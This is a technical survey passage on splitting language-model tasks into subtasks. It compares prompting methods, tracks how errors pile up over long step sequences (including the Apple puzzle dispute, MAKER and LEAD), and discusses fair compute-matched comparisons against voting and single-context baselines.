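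| Task | Chain of thought | ReAct | Plan-and-execute | Graph of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.2 / 396 | 91.7 / 2,700 | 92.3 / 2,443 | 90.7 / 1,943 |
| Hard competition maths (MATH) | 50.7 / 890 | 44.8 / 5,866 | 52.1 / 10,521 | 48.1 / 4,330 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 86.3 / 725 | 90.1 / 3,422 | 83.2 / 7,887 | 84.0 / 3,857 |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.8 / 591 | 62.0 / 3,552 | 62.8 / 8,630 | 64.6 / 3,432 |
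| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.2 / 816 | 63.0 / 4,966 | 54.2 / 18,784 | 64.1 / 6,596 |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 63.0 / 1,467 | 53.5 / 5,181 | 63.2 / 8,255 | 65.5 / 6,600 |

Splitting school maths problems used five to seven times as many tokens and slightly lowered the score. On competition maths, plan-and-execute gained 1.4 points while using twelve times as many tokens. The clear gains came from the story tasks, where the model must answer five or ten trivia questions and work the answers into a story, and is scored on the share of answers that appear in the story. The trivia questions are unrelated, so a model loses little by answering them separately, and the graph of subtasks gained 13 to 15 points. Plan-and-execute did badly with ten questions and used 23 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, probably in part because each call reread a growing list of earlier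 results.

Liu and colleagues recommend a chain of thought for maths, ReAct for code, and a graph of subtasks for writing. The maths recommendation is well supported for this model, but the evidence for using ReAct for code comes mainly from HumanEval. When they used another model to grade answers to open-ended coding questions, chain of thought scored 6.76 out of 10 and ReAct 6.35. In the same test, the graph had almost no lead in writing. It scored 8.53, against 8.47 for a prompt that asked for a plan and its execution in a single call and used about a sixth of the tokens. The graph's large gain on the story tasks may be due more to the amount of trivia in those tasks than to anything about writing.

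None of these runs gave chain of thought the extra tokens that the other methods used, so the table can't show whether splitting the task was the best use of them.

The best method varies, so Liu and colleagues had the model pick one for each question. The model then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and if the rating was below 0.7, the program tried another method. On HotpotQA this scored 65.3 using 1,640 tokens. The graph of subtasks scored almost the same but used four times as many. About 85% of the accepted answers came from methods that need only one call. The rating step seems to matter, because without it the score on HumanEval fell from 88.6 to 86.0. On stories with ten trivia answers, though, the program scored only 55.7, gaining about a third as much as the graph did. The model usually stayed with a method that used few tokens when one that used more would have helped.

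They also tested whether a stronger decomposer or stronger solvers helped more. On MATH, using a larger model for the solvers raised accuracy far more than using one to write the plan, so a limited budget is better spent on the solvers. This result counts somewhat against the factored cognition hypothesis, which requires good decomposition to leave pieces that a weak solver can manage, because the pieces here apparently remained hard.

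### Early tests with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI made an early attempt to test factored cognition on a language model, using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The main task was nested arithmetic. At depth 3, for example, the model had to do at least three operations in the right order. Each prompt contained ten solved examples.

| Measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
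| Accuracy with steps | 66.35% | 39.45% | 17.20% |
| Accuracy of a direct answer | 15.40% | 4.40% | 1.60% |
| Accuracy of a direct answer with padding | 13.90% | 2.75% | 1.45% |
| Steps that were wrong | 33.78% | 59.28% | 79.61% |
| Malformed responses | 4.50% | 25.75% | 46.25% |

In the padded runs, EleutherAI added spaces before the equals sign to make the text as long as it would have been with the steps. The padding did not improve performance, and neither did the rows of dots in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. At greater depth, GPT-3 made more mistakes per step. It also made errors with the brackets, which left nearly half its responses at depth 3 malformed.

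GPT-3 wrote all the steps itself in one context, as in ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1) = ((18 + 7) × 1 − 1) = (25 × 1 − 1), and so on, so this was a chain of thought, although EleutherAI described it as decomposition. The baseline was a direct answer, so the results measure how much GPT-3 gained from writing its steps down. We can't tell from them whether separate calls would have done better than a chain.

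A second experiment, by EleutherAI, did use separate model calls. EleutherAI defined a series of functions, each of which called the previous one twice, so the work doubled with every level. It used one prompt to have GPT-3 identify the simpler values it needed and another to have it combine them. Accuracy was 22.0% at depth 1, compared with 2.8% for a direct answer, and fell to 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3. These figures may understate what the method could do, because EleutherAI's printed example prompts contain errors. In one, the worked examples don't match the function definitions above them, and in another, 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 becomes 35 + 38 instead of 32 + 44.

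GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, whatever the prompt. Guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions left out the hard part, which was turning the story into the right calculation.

### Programmers in relay

Researchers tried explicit decomposition with people before language models could do it. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had never seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

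The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. The low success rate may partly reflect how little time each problem got, which averaged about 72 minutes, or seven turns, including some reading. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

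The longest chain had 41 players and ended without a solution. The players made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code was still there on the last turn because it was hard to find in ten minutes in a program that large. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The turns that went well began with a job that a player could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

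Relay players were allowed to read everything but lacked the time, so relay tests short turns more than hidden context. Ought's other app, Mosaic, came closer to factored cognition. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), each workspace in Mosaic could limit the number of characters going in and out. Some participants acted as oracles, with full background information and an unlimited budget. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works and left the more informative ones to the other participants.

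By October 2019, Ought (2019) had switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of experts' work. It was also exploring whether language models could do the splitting, and had reached 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that each require several facts.

### Ought's programs for reading papers

In 2023 the calls went to a language model, but people still designed the program. Reppert and colleagues worked on Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answered questions about scientific papers. Their model, text-davinci-002, could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer, so most papers didn't fit. Their baseline was Elicit's method, in which a small ranking model found the most relevant paragraph and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone.

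A developer then improved the program by trial and error. The developer ran it on papers with known answers, used a visual record of every call to trace wrong answers to their source, changed that part, and ran it again. The results on held-out papers were as follows.

| Question | Baseline | Final program | Number of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
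| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-technology papers (QASPER) | 38% | 69% | 100 |

For the first question, the developers copied their own way of reading a trial. The program listed the groups of participants, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. It also asked the same question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from this second, cruder method. A keyword search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% without a language model, but it could describe the placebo in only 10% of cases.

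The other questions needed a better router. For each paragraph, Reppert and colleagues measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer wasn't mentioned there, and they kept the paragraphs where this was least likely. The method needed no training data except a few labelled cases to set one threshold. It raised the score from 55% to 78% on the groups and from 38% to 55% on QASPER. They also trained a classifier to pick passages about how well participants had kept to the treatment, which raised accuracy at that step from 72% to 94%. But experts first had to check candidate passages that several weaker models had picked from thousands of papers.

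Most of the remaining gain came from putting an expert's worked answers in the prompt, which showed the model how much detail to give. This added 8 points on the groups task, 9 on the treatment-adherence task, and 14 on QASPER. To produce the known answers for the medical tasks, two paid workers each answered every item, and an Ought employee then settled the final version, often after making substantial changes.

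To address the problem of hidden context, one step used another call to add missing background to each paragraph, in square brackets, before the solver read it. Compared with better selection alone, this raised the score on experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it from 78% to 75% on groups and from 61% to 54% on treatment adherence. Reppert and colleagues say the adherence passages were mostly clear already, so the additions introduced noise.

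The 70% on that question is also less impressive than it looks. The papers included the information for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always output "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the baseline did.

The gain on QASPER is better evidence that the program was useful beyond the papers it was built for. Reppert and colleagues designed it for medical trials and changed little except the worked examples when they moved it to another field. However, all of these gains depend on a model that couldn't fit a whole paper in its context window. Putting as much of each paper as would fit into one prompt did about as well as the Elicit baseline on the placebo questions, and a model with a longer window might have done much better.

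## Errors over long sequences of steps

Most of the tasks described so far took only a few dependent steps. Repairing a large program or checking a long proof may take thousands, so even rare mistakes add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes s steps with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, it gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. It would complete 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

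The AI researcher Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They solved it for the number of steps a model can do with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, this is

ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

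If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps, but it would let the model do a job ten times as long.

### When the formula misleads

The formula holds only if p is the same at every step, one error doesn't make another more or less likely, and the model never repairs a mistake.

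Multiplying per-step accuracies gives too pessimistic an estimate when errors cluster. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on average over many 100-step tasks, but all its errors fall in one task out of ten, where it misunderstood the instructions. It then completes 90% of the tasks, not the 37% that multiplication predicts. Self-correction also helps, since a model that catches nine out of ten errors before they do damage effectively raises its per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

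But the formula can also be too optimistic, because a model that has made one mistake may become more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing any reasoning first. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. If p were constant, that would imply an accuracy of about 95% per turn, clearly lower than the model's accuracy at the start.

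Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell from turn to turn, so carrying a wrong total forward does not fully explain the decline.

Longer contexts explained part of the decline. To test whether errors explained the rest, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

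Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. They also didn't have their reasoning from earlier turns in context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason, which supports giving each step a fresh context. Asking those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

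Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi-K2 could reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among 2025 reasoning models, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps. However, adding numbers is easier than a task in which each step depends on the one before.

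### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles involved stacking blocks and getting groups of people across a river in a small boat.

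As the puzzles grew, every reasoning model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. For several models, this happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most runs were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping.

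The errors didn't follow the simple formula. If p were constant, a model would be just as likely to get through the first 50 moves with twelve disks (4,095 moves in total) as with ten (1,023). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. Per-step accuracy measured on one puzzle can be a poor guide to accuracy on another, or even on a larger version of the same one.

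The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was a short paper written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of asking them to list all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple had tested, usually succeeded, as did Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

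The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen later described the paper as a joke filled with errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as a reason to dismiss Lawsen's paper. Its arguments still deserve separate treatment because some are weaker than others.

The weakest explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen then suggested that the models were cutting their answers short on purpose, and cited one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some of the failures. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early doesn't explain why a model would make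 an illegal move before it stopped.

The complaint about the river puzzle was correct. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing at something impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, made the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

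The programs in the reply are compatible with Apple's results. A model that writes a correct program can state the procedure, but it may still be unable to carry it out for hundreds of moves without running code. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that inability matters. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it for them. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that even ordinary chatbots have. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* adds that larger models had already overcome many of the limits described in earlier papers of this kind.

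Chan's point resolves the problem for procedures that a model can turn into a program. The model should write the program, because a computer can then run a million steps without error. But many steps can't be written as code, such as deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim. The model has to do those itself, so amplification still needs a way to keep errors in them from accumulating.

### One call per move

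Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Tower of Hanoi as finely as they could, so that each call to the language model in their system, MAKER, makes a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it writes the next move and the resulting position. A program passes these on to the next call.

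Splitting a task into steps doesn't help much on its own, since any of a million separate calls can go wrong. But it lets the system check each move easily by repeating the call. MAKER keeps requesting the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. It also discards any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requests another. Early tests had suggested that when a model gives an overlong or badly formatted response to such a simple step, its reasoning has usually gone wrong.

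To calculate the chance of success, assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The lead of the right answer then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory, and the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each call handles m steps, there are s/m such votes, and all of them have to come out right:

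p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s/m).

A puzzle with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. With one move per call and p = 0.99, the formula gives the following results.

| Required lead, k | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 34% |
| 4 | About 99% |

Success depends so sharply on k because raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The same chance of success can then be kept on a task about 99 times as long, so the k needed grows only as ln s. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, or 4.1 in the last row. The total number of calls therefore grows as s ln s, not much faster than the number of steps.

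In this model, the cost of a task grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. When each call makes m moves, two answers agree only if all m moves match, and a call gets all of them right with probability pᵐ. This multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1) compared with one move per call. At p = 0.99, the task costs 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

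For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. They first measured its error rate on a random sample of moves and found that k = 3 should be enough. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Stronger reasoning models wouldn't have helped much, because several small models had comparable error rates per move. Reasoning models also cost so much more per call that even one that made no errors would have been more expensive to use.

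### What the million moves relied on

The prompt gave the model the whole strategy in two rules: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, so the experiment tested only execution, as Meyerson and colleagues intended.

In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini chose the subtasks itself. It repeatedly split multiplications into two simpler problems, with votes on how to split them, how to solve the pieces and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. This is a step towards automatic decomposition, although schools have taught ways to split up a multiplication for centuries, and the model's training data surely included them.

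MAKER also depended on the situation being fully describable in a few lines. Each call could leave out the rest of the history because the current position, the previous move and the strategy determine the next move. In general, a state is a complete summary if knowing how it was reached wouldn't change what to do next. Probability theorists call this the Markov property.

The strategy determines what a complete summary must contain. The position of the disks would be enough for someone who could work out the best move from scratch. MAKER's calls also needed the previous move, because the strategy refers to it. In both cases somebody had to know in advance what would matter, which isn't possible in an open-ended search like the one for the network intruder.

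MAKER's third requirement was that separate attempts at the same move fail in different ways, since voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. gpt-4.1-mini mostly met this requirement. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times.

Move 10,241 of the full run was nearly an exception to this pattern and needed 18 votes. One peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Each list of disks ran from bottom to top, but some responses treated the first number as the top disk. They therefore moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was under ten smaller disks. These wrong responses also wrote the new position in different ways, which split their votes. The right answer eventually won, but nobody knows why this position was so confusing.

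Discarding long and malformed responses helped reduce such shared mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues instead allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more moves than independent errors would produce. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

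The result about larger subtasks is less certain than the million-move result because it depends on assumptions that Meyerson and colleagues didn't test. Their formula assumes that a model making 100 moves in one call can't notice and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models could do hundreds of simple steps in one turn, so the penalty for larger subtasks may be much smaller for such models. The formula also requires votes to match exactly. This works for puzzle moves, but two good summaries of a contract will rarely have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

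### Moves a model keeps getting wrong

MAKER's vote works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With k = 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With k = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time, so raising k makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

A few steps like this are easy to miss in an average. If a task has 195 steps, and a model does 193 of them perfectly and each of the other two with 40% accuracy, its average accuracy is 99.4%. Putting that average into the formula with k = 3 gives a success rate above 99.99%, but the real rate would be about 5%.

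*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, giving them the solution strategy and asking for one move per call, much as in MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini made nearly all the moves without trouble, but from n = 12 upwards it got some individual moves wrong more than half the time. It usually knew which checker to move but tended to drop a letter from a long row of identical R's when writing down the new board. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, so this problem doesn't arise, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

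A call that sees only the current board can't tell that an earlier call lost a checker, and a wrong board is all that later calls have to work with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their solution, called LEAD, brings back a little context when the model seems unsure:

1. Ask for the next move n times, each time in a fresh context. If all the answers agree, accept the move.
2. If they disagree, ask for the next eight moves in one response. Do this once from the current board and once from the board one move earlier.
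3. If the response that started one move earlier doesn't begin with the move that the system has already accepted, discard it and ask again.
4. Count what each response gives for the current move as one vote. Repeat from the second step until one answer leads by three votes.

The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, in per cent. MAKER and the method in the voting column both required a lead of three votes, but only MAKER discarded suspicious responses.

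| Model | n | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
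| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle at n = 16 and never at n = 15, so task length was not the deciding factor. A board size is hard if it includes a position that the model consistently gets wrong. Even with voting, o4-mini failed every time on a 195-move puzzle, while gpt-4.1-mini made more than a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

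Models seem to get the hard moves right because they start earlier. At n = 13, o4-mini never succeeded when its eight-move responses started only from the current board. When they started from the earlier board as well, but stopped as soon as they reached the current move, it succeeded 28% of the time. Looking further ahead raised this to 76%. On its hardest move at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Sinha and colleagues had found that errors in the context lead to more errors, and these results show that a correct move in the context also makes the next one more likely to be correct.

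At n = 13, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per puzzle with voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD also relies on disagreement in the first round of answers to identify hard moves. On the largest boards for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the answers often contained the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 votes in the first round to get any disagreement. This raised GPT-5.2's token use to about 43 million for 323 moves.

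### How small a subtask should be

A subtask should be small enough that the right answer is the model's most common answer. Meyerson and colleagues give this as the main condition for their method, and without it voting makes the results worse. But splitting a hard step further doesn't always make it easier. Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini on the two halves of a checkers move, choosing it and writing down the new board. Even with 32 votes, writing down the board was about as unreliable as doing both, so a separate call for each half would have gained little. They think numbering the checkers might help more, but they didn't try it. A few lines of code could update the board without error, but the experiment didn't allow tools.

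There is also little reason to split a task into single steps when the steps are easy. Ten moves per call at p = 0.99 cost only 9% more than one move per call, according to MAKER's formula. The formula omits the cost of processing the rules and strategy again in every call, so ten-move calls might well be cheaper in practice.

Larger pieces can be more reliable. Pushkin and Abbé also let the models make as many moves as they wanted before starting again from the latest board in a fresh context. Most models did worse this way than with one move per call, but GPT-5.2 did better on the larger boards. Pushkin and Abbé think this is because the restarts often fell on easy positions, so the model had several correct moves in its context to build on by the time it reached a hard one.

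The best size therefore depends on the model and can change from one step to the next. For routine steps, short calls work well if a complete summary of the state is available. A difficult step may need some of what came before it, and an easy way to detect such a step is to check whether repeated attempts disagree. This check misses steps where a model makes the same mistake every time. A different model might catch some of these mistakes, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the models mostly had trouble with different moves, but they haven't tested combining them.

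## Comparisons at equal compute

LEAD beat simple voting, and plan-and-execute beat a chain of thought on competition maths, but both needed far more tokens. Using more tokens isn't in itself a flaw in an amplification method, but the same tokens could have gone into a longer chain of thought, or into several separate attempts and a vote. If a system that divides the task beats one short attempt, we can't tell whether the division or the extra tokens made the difference.

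### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed standard for such comparisons, lists six resources that researchers could hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. The choice affects the result. Thinking tokens exclude prompts, so they don't count the extra reading when ten workers each read a long document instead of one. Total tokens include that reading. Money includes it too, but weights it differently, since providers often charge different prices for input and output. Elapsed time favours subagents that run in parallel, even if they use more of everything else.

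Counting calls can also mislead. Suppose K copies of a model debate for T rounds, and from the second round onwards each copy reads what the others wrote in the previous one. The whole debate then costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

independent attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With three copies, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate makes nine calls but costs as much as 15 attempts.

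When agents act in an environment, such as a web browser, it is easy to give a team more computation than a single agent without noticing. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic makes two or three calls for every action, while a single agent makes one. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) points out that comparing them over the same number of attempts at the task therefore gives the team extra computation. The paper fixed the total number of calls instead and found that multi-agent structure did not beat a single frozen agent.

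The bias can also favour the single agent. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent had the prompts for every role in its context and used roughly four times as many tokens as the team. The single agent scored slightly higher than the team with reasoning models and slightly lower with other models.

Exact equality is hard to achieve, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that it often isn't necessary. If a single agent does at least as well as a team while using no more of a resource, the team's structure brought no benefit at that budget. We can credit the structure with a gain only if the single agent had at least as much of the resource as the team.

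### Voting on the same budget

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several prompting methods with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from many independent chains of thought. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among other models, and allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question in the main test. The other methods included a three-round debate between six copies of the model, which takes 18 calls, and Reflexion, in which the model criticises its answer and tries again, up to ten times.

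At equal budgets, voting beat both on most of the five datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA. Least-to-most prompting, which had looked strong against a single chain of thought, also failed to beat voting in most cases. On HotpotQA, however, a prompt that asked for a plan first, combined with voting, did better than voting on ordinary chains of thought.

In the first round of the debate, six copies of the model answer independently, which is the same procedure as self-consistency. The extra tokens go to the later rounds, where each copy reads the others' answers. This makes every call longer and the answers more alike. Voting benefits from independent attempts, which the later rounds don't supply.

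Search beat voting by a wide margin in one case, when GPT-4 explored and pruned several lines of working on the Game of 24, although this needed a lot of compute. GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same search than with voting. Wang and colleagues found that such methods depend heavily on how well a model judges its own partial work, and the models of 2024 often judged it badly.

Later comparisons follow the same pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of these cases, the system did no better than that baseline. In the other 70 it did better, though the baseline sometimes had a smaller budget. Across all cases with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points below it.

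In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt got 67.0% right across 14 combinations of model and dataset, a debate among five copies got 71.5%, and a vote on the five copies' answers from before the debate got 74.7%. Debate beat a single attempt, but the discussion itself used more tokens and lowered accuracy by about three points compared with the vote.

These results concern voting, though, which differs from single-context reasoning because the attempts run in separate contexts and share nothing. Many of the methods that did worse also gave every copy of the model the whole question, so their results are better evidence about discussion than about decomposition.

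### One context against five designs

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one continuous chain of thought with several ways of dividing the work among agents, holding the number of thinking tokens fixed. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets whose answers depend on several facts about the world. They used only the MuSiQue questions that need a chain of four facts. The models had no tools.

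In the baseline, one call gets the whole thinking budget. The five other designs split it:

- **Sequential:** A planner writes ordered steps, one worker does each step, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
- **Parallel subtasks:** A planner writes independent subtasks, and workers do them separately.
- **Parallel roles:** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
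- **Debate:** Two copies answer and criticise each other, and a judge chooses.
- **Ensemble:** Several copies answer independently, and a judge chooses.

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking-token budget | One context | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
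| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A single context has the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say the models produce hardly any useful reasoning in any design. The sequential and parallel-subtask designs, the only ones that divide the question, never catch up with the single context. The other three designs, which let each worker attempt or examine the whole question, come within a point of it at 10,000 tokens. In this experiment, dividing the question seems to hurt performance more than using separate contexts does.

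The budget is only a ceiling, and the three designs use far more tokens to get that close. With a ceiling of 10,000, Qwen used 1,462 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question in a single context and 6,230 in the ensemble, but the single context was more accurate (27.1% against 24.5%). The count also leaves out the prompts given to each extra worker. Matching by ceiling and leaving out these prompts both favour the three designs, so Tran and Kiela's counting method does not explain the single context's lead.

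Even in the sequential design, each worker reads the original question, the full plan and the outputs of earlier steps, and misses only the thinking behind those outputs. An error analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue suggests that losing this thinking can lead to wrong answers. At 1,000 tokens, the model answered 124 questions correctly in one context but incorrectly in the sequential design. For 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the workers' thinking but not in the final answer.

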